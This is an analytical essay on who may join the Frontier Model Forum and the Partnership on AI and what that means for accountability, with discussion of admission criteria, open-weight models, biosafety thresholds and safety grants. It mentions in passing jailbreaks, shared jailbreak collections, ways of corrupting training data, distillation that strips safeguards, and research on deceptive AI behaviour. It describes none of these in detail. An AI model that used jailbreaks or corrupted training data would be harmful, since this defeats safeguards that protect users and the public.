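# Who May Join: Membership of the Frontier Model Forum and the Partnership on AI, and What It Means for Accountability and Effectiveness

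## The two bodies and the question of who belongs

The Frontier Model Forum (the Forum) and the Partnership on AI (the Partnership) are American non-profits that publish guidance on developing and using artificial intelligence responsibly. Large technology companies founded both. The Forum has six members, all of them AI developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Partnership has more than a hundred partners. In its annual report for 2025, Partnership on AI (2026) lists the ACLU, the BBC, UNICEF and the Oxford Internet Institute alongside Apple, IBM and Mastercard. The list also includes every Forum member except Anthropic, so the two bodies differ mainly in which other organisations belong.

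The Forum takes its name from the frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the state of the art. Which models qualify therefore changes as the technology advances. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) notes that legislators have instead set thresholds based on computing power, at 10^25 operations in EU law and 10^26 in California and New York.

### How the two bodies began

The Partnership on AI is almost seven years older than the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon, Facebook (now Meta), IBM, Microsoft, Google and Google's laboratory DeepMind announced it in New York on September 28, 2016. According to IBM's press release, reprinted in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), it would conduct research and recommend best practices on matters such as fairness, transparency and the reliability of AI systems. The founders promised at the outset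 to share leadership with academics, user advocates and other outsiders, and to give corporate and non-corporate members equal representation on the board. In DeepMind's *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, Suleyman (2016) called for "new models of open collaboration and accountability". Apple joined soon afterwards. According to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, the first board had six directors from companies and six from civil society, universities and philanthropy.

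Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum on July 26, 2023. Their joint announcement described an "industry body" that would draw on its members' technical and operational expertise (Anthropic, 2023). It welcomed other organisations that also developed frontier models, showed a strong commitment to safety and would contribute to the work. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024 (Frontier Model Forum, 2024).

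The four founders said they would consult civil society and governments on the Forum's design, and that an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" would help guide its strategy. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, one from each company, and mentions no advisory board. Outside experts take part in the Forum's work, for instance in a regular working group on biological risks, but only as advisers to the companies that govern it.

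The two bodies also work on different subjects. The Forum concentrates on severe risks to public safety, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. It writes issue briefs and technical reports and helps to fund outside safety research. Since March 2025 it has also run an agreement under which members share confidential information about threats to their models and dangerous capabilities in them. The Partnership covers a wider range of subjects. Its 2025 output included work on AI-generated media, the effects of AI on workers, and how companies disclose the risks of the AI they use.

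No statute gives either body authority over developers. Neither can fine a company, license a model or stop a release, and a developer can ignore a Forum brief or a Partnership framework without breaking the law. It still matters who writes this voluntary guidance, because it can come to carry more force if a standards organisation, a regulator or a legislature takes it up. Both bodies hope for this. Supporting standards development is one of the Forum's three mandates, and the Partnership reports that it helped shape the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which EU authorities have since approved as meeting the requirements of the AI Act.

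### A trade association and a charity

The Forum is exempt from American income tax under section 501(c)(6) of the Internal Revenue Code, and the Partnership under section 501(c)(3). Each exemption requires the organisation to have a particular purpose.

Section 501(c)(6) covers business leagues, including trade associations. The IRS, the US tax authority, defines a business league as an association of persons with a common business interest, whose purpose is to promote that interest. Its activities must improve conditions for a whole line of business rather than serve individual members, and its earnings may not go to those members. It may lobby on matters relevant to its purpose, and the IRS's *Audit Technique Guide* accepts lobbying as a league's only activity.

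Section 501(c)(3) covers charities, and its terms are stricter. A charity must organise and operate exclusively for exempt purposes, which include charitable, scientific and educational ones, and the IRS forbids it to operate for the benefit of private interests. It may not make lobbying a substantial part of its work, or campaign for or against political candidates. In return, its donors can usually deduct their gifts from taxable income. Under the law, a trade association is supposed to advance its members' shared interests, but a charity that did the same for its corporate donors would risk losing its tax exemption.

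The purposes attached to the two exemptions do not determine who sits on a board. A trade association could give seats to outsiders, and companies could supply most of a charity's directors. A trade association can also serve the public. The Frontier Model Forum states that it provides public benefits related to AI safety and does not lobby, though the law does not bar it from lobbying.

Outsiders did not expect the Forum to have a policy against lobbying. On the day of the launch, Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be...*, described a trade organisation that meant to help craft regulation, and suggested that the AI industry might now have its first real lobby. Three years later the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that he would not advocate specific policy measures (Meserole,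 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). He did recommend that policymakers build on existing information-sharing channels, including the Forum's, rather than create new ones, and that they clarify what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. He did not ask legislators to pass a particular bill, but he was advising them on a matter in which the Forum and its members have a stake, so the Forum can still influence policy under its rule against lobbying.

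The IRS generally takes a "line of business" to mean an entire industry, or all of its components within an area, and the audit guide instructs examiners to check that a league's actual membership is not merely a segment of one. The Forum's six frontier developers could be an industry of their own or the top segment of a larger AI industry, depending on where one draws the boundary. The guide treats activities that serve only a segment as a possible sign, but not proof, of a closed membership.

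Because the tax categories do not settle who governs, two other terms are more useful. A members-only body is governed solely by the companies whose conduct it addresses. In a multistakeholder body, companies share formal decision rights with civil society, academia or other affected groups. Inviting a charity to a workshop does not meet this definition, because the charity is consulted but gains no vote. The Forum is a members-only body and the Partnership is a multistakeholder one. The Forum's founders made much the same distinction in 2023 when they named the Partnership among existing "multi-stakeholder efforts".

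### Accountability and effectiveness

Critics and defenders of both bodies argue about whether they are accountable and whether they work, and the two words need pinning down.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens deliberately defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to an audience, the audience can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens calls the audience a "forum", a term that does not refer to the Frontier Model Forum. For a body that issues guidance, the questions are who may demand an explanation, what the body must disclose, and what happens if its explanation is inadequate.

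In May 2025 the Forum published a brief on biosafety thresholds, meaning the point at which a model's biological capabilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. Suppose a university virologist thinks the brief sets that point too high. She can write to the Forum, as anyone can, but she isn't entitled to a reply. If she gets one, it matters whether she can see the evidence and disagreements behind the brief or only the finished text. If the reply is poor, there is very little accountability unless someone can act on it by forcing a revision, replacing a director or withdrawing money.

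Bovens's definition does not restrict who the audience can be, so a body that answered promptly and fully to its own members and nobody else would count as accountable to them. The quarrel over membership is largely about whether that audience is enough, given that most of the people a dangerous model might harm are not part of it.

Effectiveness is the degree to which a body changes what developers do in ways that reduce risk, compared with what they would have done without it. This comparison is hard to make. For example, the Forum's July 2024 brief on security practices aimed to give a baseline understanding of how firms already approach security. That is useful to a newcomer, but a member that follows the brief may be continuing its existing practices, in which case its compliance would not show that the Forum had any effect.

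A body's effect on total risk depends on how much of the risk its members account for and how much each member cuts its own part. A member that accounts for a share *s* of all the risk and cuts its part by a fraction *c* lowers the total by *s* × *c*, and the body's effect is the sum of these reductions. For example, if a hypothetical body's members account for 90 per cent of the risk and each cut their part by 5 per cent, the total falls by 4.5 per cent. If another body's members account for only 40 per cent but each cut their part by 20 per cent, the total falls by 8 per cent. A broad membership with weak commitments can therefore reduce risk less than a narrow one with strong commitments, though with other figures it could reduce risk more.

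Both a body's influence and the risks it addresses can spread beyond its members. Non-members can read and follow its published guidance. Risk can spread through open-weight models, whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, anyone can download, run and alter. Once copies are in circulation, the developer cannot recall them or stop users from removing the safeguards. Each company decides model by model whether to publish the weights, and its choice is not always clear in advance. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Meta presented Muse Wonder in October 2026 as a match for ChatGPT and Claude, it had not said whether it would release the weights.

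The other leak is adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, against the terms of that model's owner. Meserole told the subcommittee that this transfers capabilities without their safeguards. If that is right, a careless company outside a members' body can acquire capabilities from a careful member without its consent, and the members' good conduct covers less of the risk than their market position would suggest.

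### The dispute

Defenders of a small membership first point to secrecy and speed. A working jailbreak (a prompt or technique that bypasses a model's safeguards) is dangerous to publish but valuable to another developer whose model may have the same weakness. Companies will share one only with recipients they trust, and those recipients need the expertise to use it. OpenAI's Anna Makanju said at the launch that the Forum was "well-positioned to act quickly", and Meserole similarly argued in testimony for building on trusted relationships instead of starting new institutions.

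The record partly supports this. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and have used them to improve their own systems. It is hard to imagine a hundred-member body that included newspapers and advocacy groups exchanging such material. There is less evidence of speed, since the founders promised a mechanism for sharing information in July 2023 and the members signed the agreement twenty months later.

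The case against limiting membership to companies starts with self-interest. Companies that write guidance for their own conduct have reason to ask for what they already do, or for what burdens them least, and no voting member has a reason to object. Bill Gates said in September 2026 that self-regulation is not enough for AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) covers his remark alongside news that three of the Forum's members reportedly want to create a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that sets and enforces rules for its industry, modelled on FINRA, which does this for American brokerage firms. Gates was talking about self-regulation in general, and it would be unfair to apply his remark to the Forum as though it already issued binding rules, but the criticism applies more strongly as guidance comes closer to being a rule.

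The two sides are to a fair extent discussing different activities. Secrecy is a reason to keep the exchange of jailbreaks among a few companies, but a much weaker reason to let those companies alone decide what public guidance should recommend. One could accept both arguments and ask for a closed channel for secrets and a mixed board for guidance. The Forum would presumably reply that each activity informs the other. Its members have already used what they shared in confidence to write practice documents on prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. Outsiders with a vote on such documents would have to either see at least some of the confidential material or vote without it.

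## The Forum's admission rules and who is left out

Only members vote in the Forum, and the Forum admits only companies that can build or run the most advanced AI models. A virologist who doubts a biosafety threshold therefore cannot join, and neither can her university. It is less clear which AI developers could join, but several non-members, including the makers of the strongest open-weight models, appear to be advanced enough by the Forum's own definition.

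### The three criteria

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, in a version from June 2025, sets criteria of capability, safety record and commitment to contribute.

To meet the capability criterion, a company must provide evidence that it has the expertise and resources "to develop or deploy at scale frontier AI models". The criterion concerns ability, so a well-funded laboratory might qualify before it had released anything. The "or" also seems to allow a cloud company that runs other developers' models for many customers but trains none itself. However, the introduction to the same page refers to members able to "develop and deploy" such systems, so the Forum might reject a company that only deploys them.

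The safety criterion requires the most evidence. An applicant must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must show that it supports safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society, and that it assesses the safety of its models throughout their lifecycle, through processes that may delay or suspend deployment.

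The requirement about delay is the most onerous on paper, because a company that holds back a finished model loses sales while its competitors keep selling theirs. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, for example, Anthropic did not broadly release Mythos, a model that was unusually good at hacking, and instead gave a preview to a limited set of trusted partners for defensive work. But the Forum does not require an applicant to have ever delayed or restricted a model. A company could meet the criterion even if its review committee had approved every model, provided the committee had the power to say no. The Forum also sets no minimum for what the published guidelines must contain.

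Testing procedures in this way has some merit because it is easier to check that a policy exists than that it has prevented harm. If the Forum instead judged applicants on their past decisions, its members would have wide discretion over their own competitors. But a company can meet the criterion without being especially careful, so membership is only modest evidence of good conduct.

The third criterion is a commitment to take part in the Forum's workshops and activities and to help fund its safety work for at least three years, a longer period than the Forum had existed as of June 2025.

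The Forum's membership page does not say what members pay. Its *Our mission* page says that fees from member firms fund the organisation, but gives no amounts. In his written testimony, Meserole told Congress that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations, but one cannot work out a single company's contribution from this figure. A company that wants to join writes to an email address, but the membership page does not explain who votes on an application, what majority it needs, or whether one member can block a rival. The page also does not mention reasons for refusal or a right of appeal, or list past applicants.

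The six companies' directors presumably decide on applications, though the Forum does not say so explicitly. If they do, companies are choosing which of their competitors may join, which raises a question of competition law. Outsiders can infer little from a company's absence, because it may have applied and been rejected or may never have wanted to join.

### How the wording changed

The wording of the criteria has changed. The table compares the launch announcement, the announcement that Amazon and Meta had joined, and the later membership page.

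| | July 2023 | May 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Develops and deploys frontier models | Is "actively building toward or deploying" frontier models | Has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy them at scale |
| Safety | Demonstrates a strong commitment, through technical and institutional approaches | Has a record of building safety mitigations into development | Publishes risk guidelines, has reviews that may delay deployment, supports outside research |
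| Contribution | Is willing to join initiatives and support the Forum | Has committed to contributing to its mission | Takes part in activities and gives money for at least three years |

The founders also began with a much stricter definition of a frontier model. The launch text, as Anthropic published it, defines frontier models as large-scale models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, almost no model could meet this definition, because a model already on the market is an existing model and cannot exceed itself. Even if each model is compared only with the others, only one can be ahead of all the rest at any moment, so the four founders could not all have qualified. They presumably meant something looser, such as models at or beyond the state of the art.

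The Frontier Model Forum used softer language when it admitted Amazon and Meta. It said that both companies, like all its members, had to show they were "actively building toward or deploying frontier AI models". That wording covers a company that does not yet have a frontier model. It would be unwise to read too much into a phrase from a press announcement, but Meta may well have been in that position when it joined. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* is about a model that Meta launched in April 2026, almost two years after joining. The Decoder was using "frontier model" in its ordinary sense, though, and some of Meta's earlier models may have met the Forum's definition.

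By September 2024 the Frontier Model Forum had adopted a new definition, which it still used two years later. The Forum calls this version "intentionally more expansive" and says it is meant to include more of those who could contribute to its work. Since 2023, the Forum has relaxed its stated test of capability while asking for more specific evidence on safety and money.

### The twelve-month test

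Under the new definition, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The comparison may use a range of ordinary performance benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities. A model can therefore qualify even if many newer models outperform it.

Suppose that the best available model improves steadily. A laboratory can then pass with a new model that is less than 12 months behind the best, because it only has to beat models that are at least 12 months old. If the new model matches the best one from *L* months before its release, it qualifies for 12 − *L* months, until the model it matched has been in wide use for a year. A laboratory with a lag of four months therefore has a qualifying model for eight months, and one with a lag of seven months has one for five. To hold the status without a break, a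 laboratory would have to release a new model at least that often.

Two estimates from 2026 put the relevant lag well under a year, although they measure different things. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares open-weight models with closed ones only on hacking. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, ranging from those a technically minded novice could do to those that need an expert. It also tested them on long attacks in simulated computer networks, which they had to carry out on their own. The best open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

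Meserole gave the other estimate at the House hearing in June 2026, which Hendrix (2026) transcribed in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. He compared leading American models with leading foreign ones, open or closed, and did not limit the comparison to hacking. He said the gap had once been 12 to 18 months and was now "four to six months, something like that". His estimate is the rougher of the two because it was a spoken answer and he described no method.

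The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and AISI judged it the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it ran its tests. To count as a frontier model then, GLM-5.2 had to beat every model that had been in wide use since June 2025 or earlier. It performed like Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on AISI's short tasks, and got as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, in the simulated networks. Both are newer than the models it had to beat, and AISI saw hacking abilities advance rapidly up to February 2026, so GLM-5.2 should have qualified comfortably. By the same reasoning, it stopped qualifying on the network tests in November 2026, when Opus 4.5 had been out for a year, but it should still qualify on the short tasks until February 2027.

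AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results. Amazon (2026) published a broader comparison when it announced its Ergo model, giving scores for 13 models on 12 measures of coding, science, machine learning and professional work. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, outscored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on all 12. GPT-5.5 had been out for only about eight months by then, so Kimi was ahead of a closed model newer than any the definition would compare it with. Amazon chose the benchmarks and ran many of the tests itself, but it had no obvious reason to make a competitor look good.

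If Meserole's older figure is right, the leading foreign laboratories would once have failed the 12-month test, but could pass it now without the Forum changing its wording, because they have caught up. They might have passed even then. In testimony to the House's select committee on China, Mahmood cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023.

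The definition still leaves the Forum some room for judgement. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Opus 4.5 on AISI's short tasks. In the main simulated network, however, it fell below Sonnet 4.5, which is weaker than Opus 4.5 and was released seven months before V4-Pro. The Forum names no benchmarks and does not say how it would treat a mixed result. The phrase "widely deployed" also matters, because the clock does not start for a model that only a few trusted partners can use, such as the Mythos preview. Members that hold back their strongest models therefore keep the standard for outsiders lower than it would otherwise be.

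Even so, the leading open-weight laboratories are within the limit on either estimate, and the criterion strictly requires only the expertise and resources to produce such a model. So capability alone does not explain why they are outside the Forum.

### Who could join

Just Security notes that the Forum's members do not include SpaceXAI or any start-ups or smaller companies, but it does not say whether any of them applied. One can still consider which admission rules some plausible applicants would struggle to meet.

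Moonshot would pass on capability, and the Forum's criteria don't restrict where a company is based. Formally, its application would depend on whether it met the safety criterion by publishing suitable guidelines and showing that its reviews might delay a release. In practice, export-control law might also limit what the other members could share with a Chinese company in confidence. Another obstacle would be an accusation involving Anthropic, which has a seat on the Forum's board. According to Just Security, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model in developing Kimi K3.

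No published criterion mentions distillation. To refuse Moonshot on that ground, the Forum would have to read the safety criterion broadly or use discretion it has not described. An application from Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, would raise the same questions about location and confidentiality. There is no record of whether either company has applied.

Mistral, a French developer, is a more awkward case for the Forum because the practical objections to admitting it are weaker. In Amazon's comparison, Mistral's open-weight model, Mistral Large 4, beat GPT-5.5 on eight of the 12 measures. The Forum's test is easier because the models Mistral has to beat are older than GPT-5.5. Mistral Large 4 also outscored Meta's entry, Muse Spark Open, on all 12 measures, though Meta has other models. Capability therefore probably does not block Mistral, and an application would depend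 on its safety procedures and willingness to pay. There is no evidence in the record that Mistral has applied.

SpaceX now owns xAI, the developer of the Grok models, and a company of that size probably has the expertise and resources to develop a frontier model. If one of the published criteria keeps it out, it is probably the one on safety or the one on contributing. SpaceX may equally have chosen not to join.

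Nvidia makes the chips on which most developers train their models, but it also publishes its own open-weight models. Its Nemotron 3 Ultra scored below GPT-5.5 on every measure in Amazon's comparison, often by a wide margin. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, Nemotron scored 3.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 69.2. These results make it doubtful that Nvidia's existing models would pass the Forum's test, though they don't prove that Nemotron fails it, because GPT-5.5 is less than a year old. Nvidia could reply that the criterion is about expertise and resources, and few companies have more of either. Again, there is no sign that Nvidia has applied.

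Nvidia has formed the Nemotron Coalition, whose members will pool data, expertise and computing power to build open models. GamesBeat's *Nvidia launches Nemotron Coalition of AI labs to boost frontier models* lists eight partners, including Mistral, Perplexity and Reflection AI, and none of the eight belongs to the Forum. The coalition's first project is a model that Mistral and Nvidia will develop together. The coalition suggests that developers who favour open weights have other groups to join, although it doesn't replace the Forum's exchange of information about threats.

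A small start-up would have trouble meeting two of the criteria. It probably could not develop or deploy a frontier model "at scale", and a company with money for 18 months cannot credibly promise to pay for three years. A specialised start-up would also have trouble because a frontier model must be "general-purpose". For example, a firm of 30 people might have a model that only designs proteins, but does so better than any other. That model could matter a great deal for biological weapons, one of the Forum's main concerns, yet it would not count as a frontier model. The firm could not join, though the Forum plans to pilot information-sharing with non-members.

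METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI models, fails the capability criterion despite its expertise because it neither develops nor deploys them. The safety criterion requires member companies to support third-party evaluations, so a developer can improve its chances of joining by supporting the kind of work METR does, but doing that work cannot qualify METR itself. Civil-society groups are in the same position. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, sent an analyst to testify alongside Meserole in June 2026. The Forum's rules would exclude it even if it published an exemplary safety policy and offered to pay for ten years.

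The published criteria therefore rule out evaluators and campaigners by design, and most start-ups in practice. They do not clearly rule out any of the large developers on the list.

### Open weights inside the Forum

The Forum's safety criterion fits closed models better than open-weight ones, but an open-weight developer that tested its models thoroughly before release could still meet it. The criterion requires processes that may lead to delay *or* suspension. An open-weight developer cannot suspend the deployment of copies it cannot recall, but it can delay the release and continue to assess the model "throughout its lifecycle". The absence of Moonshot, DeepSeek, Mistral and Nvidia can nonetheless make the Forum look like a group for companies that keep their models closed.

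One such developer, Meta, joined the Forum in May 2024, while it was still releasing its Llama models openly. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) dates the start of that open-weight family to February 2023. In the announcement that Meta was joining, Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, spoke of the company's long commitment to a "safer and open AI ecosystem".

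Meta has since changed course twice. Muse Spark, released in April 2026, was its first model without open weights, according to The Decoder. In August, Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that the company intended to focus on open-weight language models. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* adds that Glimmer came with the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and that Meta promised to open Muse Spark 1.2 as well. Meta seems to have kept that promise, since Amazon's December comparison lists Muse Spark Open as an open-weight model. But Meta made no such promise for Muse Wonder when it presented that model in October. Its current policy is thus to release much of its work openly and to decide case by case on its strongest models.

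Amazon released Ergo on December 1, 2026. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) describes it as the first open-weight model that Amazon developed itself, with 1.1 trillion parameters. Amazon says it is the best American open-weight model on all seven coding benchmarks the company reports. Ergo scored 65.4 on Amazon's internal software engineering test, compared with 58.6 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 85.3 for the closed Opus 5.5.

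Google (Gemma), OpenAI (gpt-oss) and Microsoft (Phi) have also published model weights, but Google and OpenAI keep their flagship models closed. Anthropic sells only closed models.

The Forum has no member that regularly publishes the weights of its strongest models. This gap is fairly recent and does not come from the admission rules. Meta was such a member from 2024 until it launched Muse Spark, and it might be again if it released the weights of Muse Wonder or a successor. Amazon might become one too, though it has made only one open-weight release so far. Most candidates outside the Forum were also foreign. Jack Cable, who runs the software security company Corridor, told the June hearing that no frontier open-weight models came from the United States. If so, the Forum could hardly have found an American company to represent that approach at the time, unless it admitted one that was still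 behind the frontier.

### The letter of July 2026

A public letter in the summer of 2026 showed the six members' positions on open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the letter to the debut of Kimi K3, which came close to American frontier models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs it accused of distillation.

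The letter appears on Microsoft's website as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated July 24. The signatories ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. They concede that open weights carry real risks but argue that defenders need capable models as much as attackers do, and that open models let many more people find and fix faults. They also defend distillation as a common and legitimate technique, while accepting that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" call for targeted remedies.

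The copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* that Nvidia posted has 25 signatures, including those of only two Forum members, Meta and Microsoft. Google and OpenAI, which offer mostly closed models, signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Amazon also signed. By August 3, more than 270 organisations had signed, including Mistral, Nvidia and SpaceX from outside the Forum. Anthropic was the only one of the Forum's six members that had not signed.

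Five of the six members signed the letter, and the split does not match the divide between open and closed products. OpenAI signed, though it makes its money mainly from closed models. The letter commits nobody to publishing anything, so signing it does not show that a member would welcome Moonshot or Mistral into the Forum.

Anthropic's refusal was narrower than it may have looked. In its published response, Anthropic denied ever seeking a ban on open-weight models as a category. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good", but he disputed the claim that openness tends to favour defenders. In biology, he argued, a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case. Anthropic therefore wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo safety tests before release.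 An open-weight developer could accept that condition, and one that already ran such tests and let them delay a release would have met much of the Forum's safety criterion.

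## What members receive: board seats, a say over guidance and confidential information

A developer that met the Forum's admission criteria and paid its fees would get a board seat, help write the guidance and receive the warnings that members share in confidence. Anyone can read the guidance without joining. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, the latest from July 2026.

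### The board and its budget

The six directors on the Forum's operating board oversee its executive director, Chris Meserole. The Frontier Model Forum's annual report for 2024–2025 gives their job titles:

| Company | Director's job title |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Head of Global Affairs |
| Google DeepMind | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs |
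| Meta | Director AI Policy and Governance |
| Microsoft | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| OpenAI | Head of National Security Policy |

Four of the six titles mention policy, public affairs or global affairs, and none belongs to a head of safety research or security engineering. A title is weak evidence of what a person knows, and the companies' specialists take part in the Forum's workshops. But most of the people who oversee the guidance appear to have jobs dealing with governments, so they are likely to notice how a brief's wording would read if a regulator copied it into a rule. That might make the guidance more practical, or make them more reluctant to ask for anything new.

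Neither the annual report nor the Forum's governance page explains how the directors vote or which decisions they leave to Meserole. If each director has one vote, Anthropic has as much voting power as Google or Amazon, which are far larger.

Membership is cheap by these companies' standards. The Forum's operating revenue was $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025. Member fees fund the Forum, so its six members paid an average of $500,000 each in fiscal 2025, though the Forum does not say whether they all pay the same. A fee of that size could deter a start-up but would hardly deter SpaceX. Programmes took 61 per cent of spending in 2025, up from 55 per cent, and most of the rest went on administration. With such a small budget, the Forum probably also relies heavily on experts paid by others.

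When the Frontier Model Forum launched, Fortune (2023) reported that its founders had promised an advisory board "over the coming months". In September 2024 the Forum still wrote on its website that a global advisory board, with leaders from academia and civil society, would inform its work. Two years later it had removed that sentence. The Forum's list of news items includes the appointment of its executive director and the awards of research grants, but no announcement of an advisory board.

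The advisory board therefore almost certainly never existed. It would have had no vote, but its members could have objected or resigned in public, and people would have noticed. An expert who attends a workshop and dislikes the result has much less leverage, especially if nobody outside the workshop knows she attended.

### From workshop to publication

The Forum's May 2025 brief on biosafety thresholds came out of its work on AI and biology. Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* lists developing common approaches to capability and risk thresholds as one aim of that work. According to the annual report, the Forum held bi-monthly meetings of biosafety experts from inside and outside the companies, which informed the brief and two earlier ones. A footnote in the brief says that people from academia, industry and government discussed the thresholds, but it does not mention civil society.

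The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes several kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is based on the processing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A risk threshold sets an unacceptable likelihood and severity of harm. This is the most direct approach, but likelihood and severity are very hard to estimate. A capability threshold is based on what the model can do, and the Forum prefers it as a compromise. An outcome-based threshold is based on how much the model would help someone bring about a particular scenario.

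The Forum compared published safety frameworks to find a consensus, and it names only those of its six members. Each includes some version of a test for whether a model significantly helps people with little scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they could use. The Forum made this test its core threshold.

This method favours what the members already do. The full consensus covers only the dangers that trigger action under all six members' frameworks. Several members also had a threshold for models that help trained scientists or state programmes, but others did not. The Forum reported full consensus only on help to low-skilled actors and said that help to experts may also need monitoring. If the Forum kept to this method, admitting more companies could remove dangers from the consensus but never add any.

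The members' versions of the shared test also use different baselines. OpenAI compared a model's help with what a novice could do using the tools of 2021, Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, and Amazon with whatever research and tools are publicly available. The same model could add much more to the resources of 2021 than to those of 2025, and so cross one company's threshold but not another's. The Forum itself pointed out this problem and acknowledged that nobody had defined "significant" help, which leaves each developer to judge for itself.

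Outsiders may have improved the brief a great deal, but readers can't tell, because the Forum does not name the experts, record where they disagreed with the companies or explain who approved the final text. It presents the threshold as the view of both AI firms and the wider biosafety community, but the evidence it gives is the six companies' own policies. The virologist might be invited to the next meeting, but she would still have no vote on the threshold, and the companies could listen to her and then publish the overlap between their existing policies.

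The members also control guidance on what outsiders should be allowed to know. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the results of biological tests into those to share with the public, those to share only with trusted experts and those a company should keep to itself. The Forum has a good reason for some secrecy, since a detailed report on how a model could help make a weapon might itself help someone make one. But the Forum describes the tiers as the preliminary thinking of its member firms, which would also have to do the disclosing.

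Members can present their shared views to governments through the Forum, too. Its publications list includes five responses to consultations by US agencies or the White House, on subjects such as the security of AI agents and the misuse of dual-use models. Meserole told Congress in a written statement that the Forum also contributes to standards efforts. A company's own policy can thus become part of an industry consensus, and then part of the advice an agency receives.

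### The AI Safety Fund

Non-members receive money through the Forum. The AI Safety Fund, which began in late 2023, is a $12 million programme of grants for outside research on AI safety and security. The Forum lists the fund's corporate supporters as the four founding members, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and its philanthropic supporters as Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation.

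The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients for work on biosafety tests, other dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. The second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients and also covered cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. It was larger than the Forum's operating revenue for the year.

One grant went to SecureBio for its Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model can help with practical problems in virus research. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can use the test, which has 322 questions, many with original photographs and micrographs. Another grant went to Nemesys Insights, which built a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats and was withholding it pending a review of whether publication would be dangerous. An outside body with no prospect of joining the Forum can therefore influence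 how members test their models, if someone funds it.

The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, managed the fund at first. The Forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was winding down. Meridian's closure prompted the change, but it also removed an intermediary between the companies and the researchers whose tests may embarrass them. All four corporate donors sit on the Forum's board, and none of the philanthropic donors does. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects that address urgent bottlenecks, so it matters who decides which bottlenecks are urgent. The annual report does not explain who chooses the recipients, or whether the philanthropic donors kept any say by other means.

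### What members tell each other

Outsiders can read the Forum's briefs and apply for its grants, but only members can join its confidential exchange of information. All six member companies had signed the agreement governing that exchange by March 2025, when the Forum published *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Before that, the Forum had alerted researchers at other members to work that Anthropic and OpenAI were publishing anyway, such as Anthropic's accounts of jailbreaks.

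The agreement is voluntary and covers three types of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or ways of corrupting a model's training data;
- threats, such as the identity of suspected attackers or signs that someone is trying to gain unauthorised access to a model;
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously.

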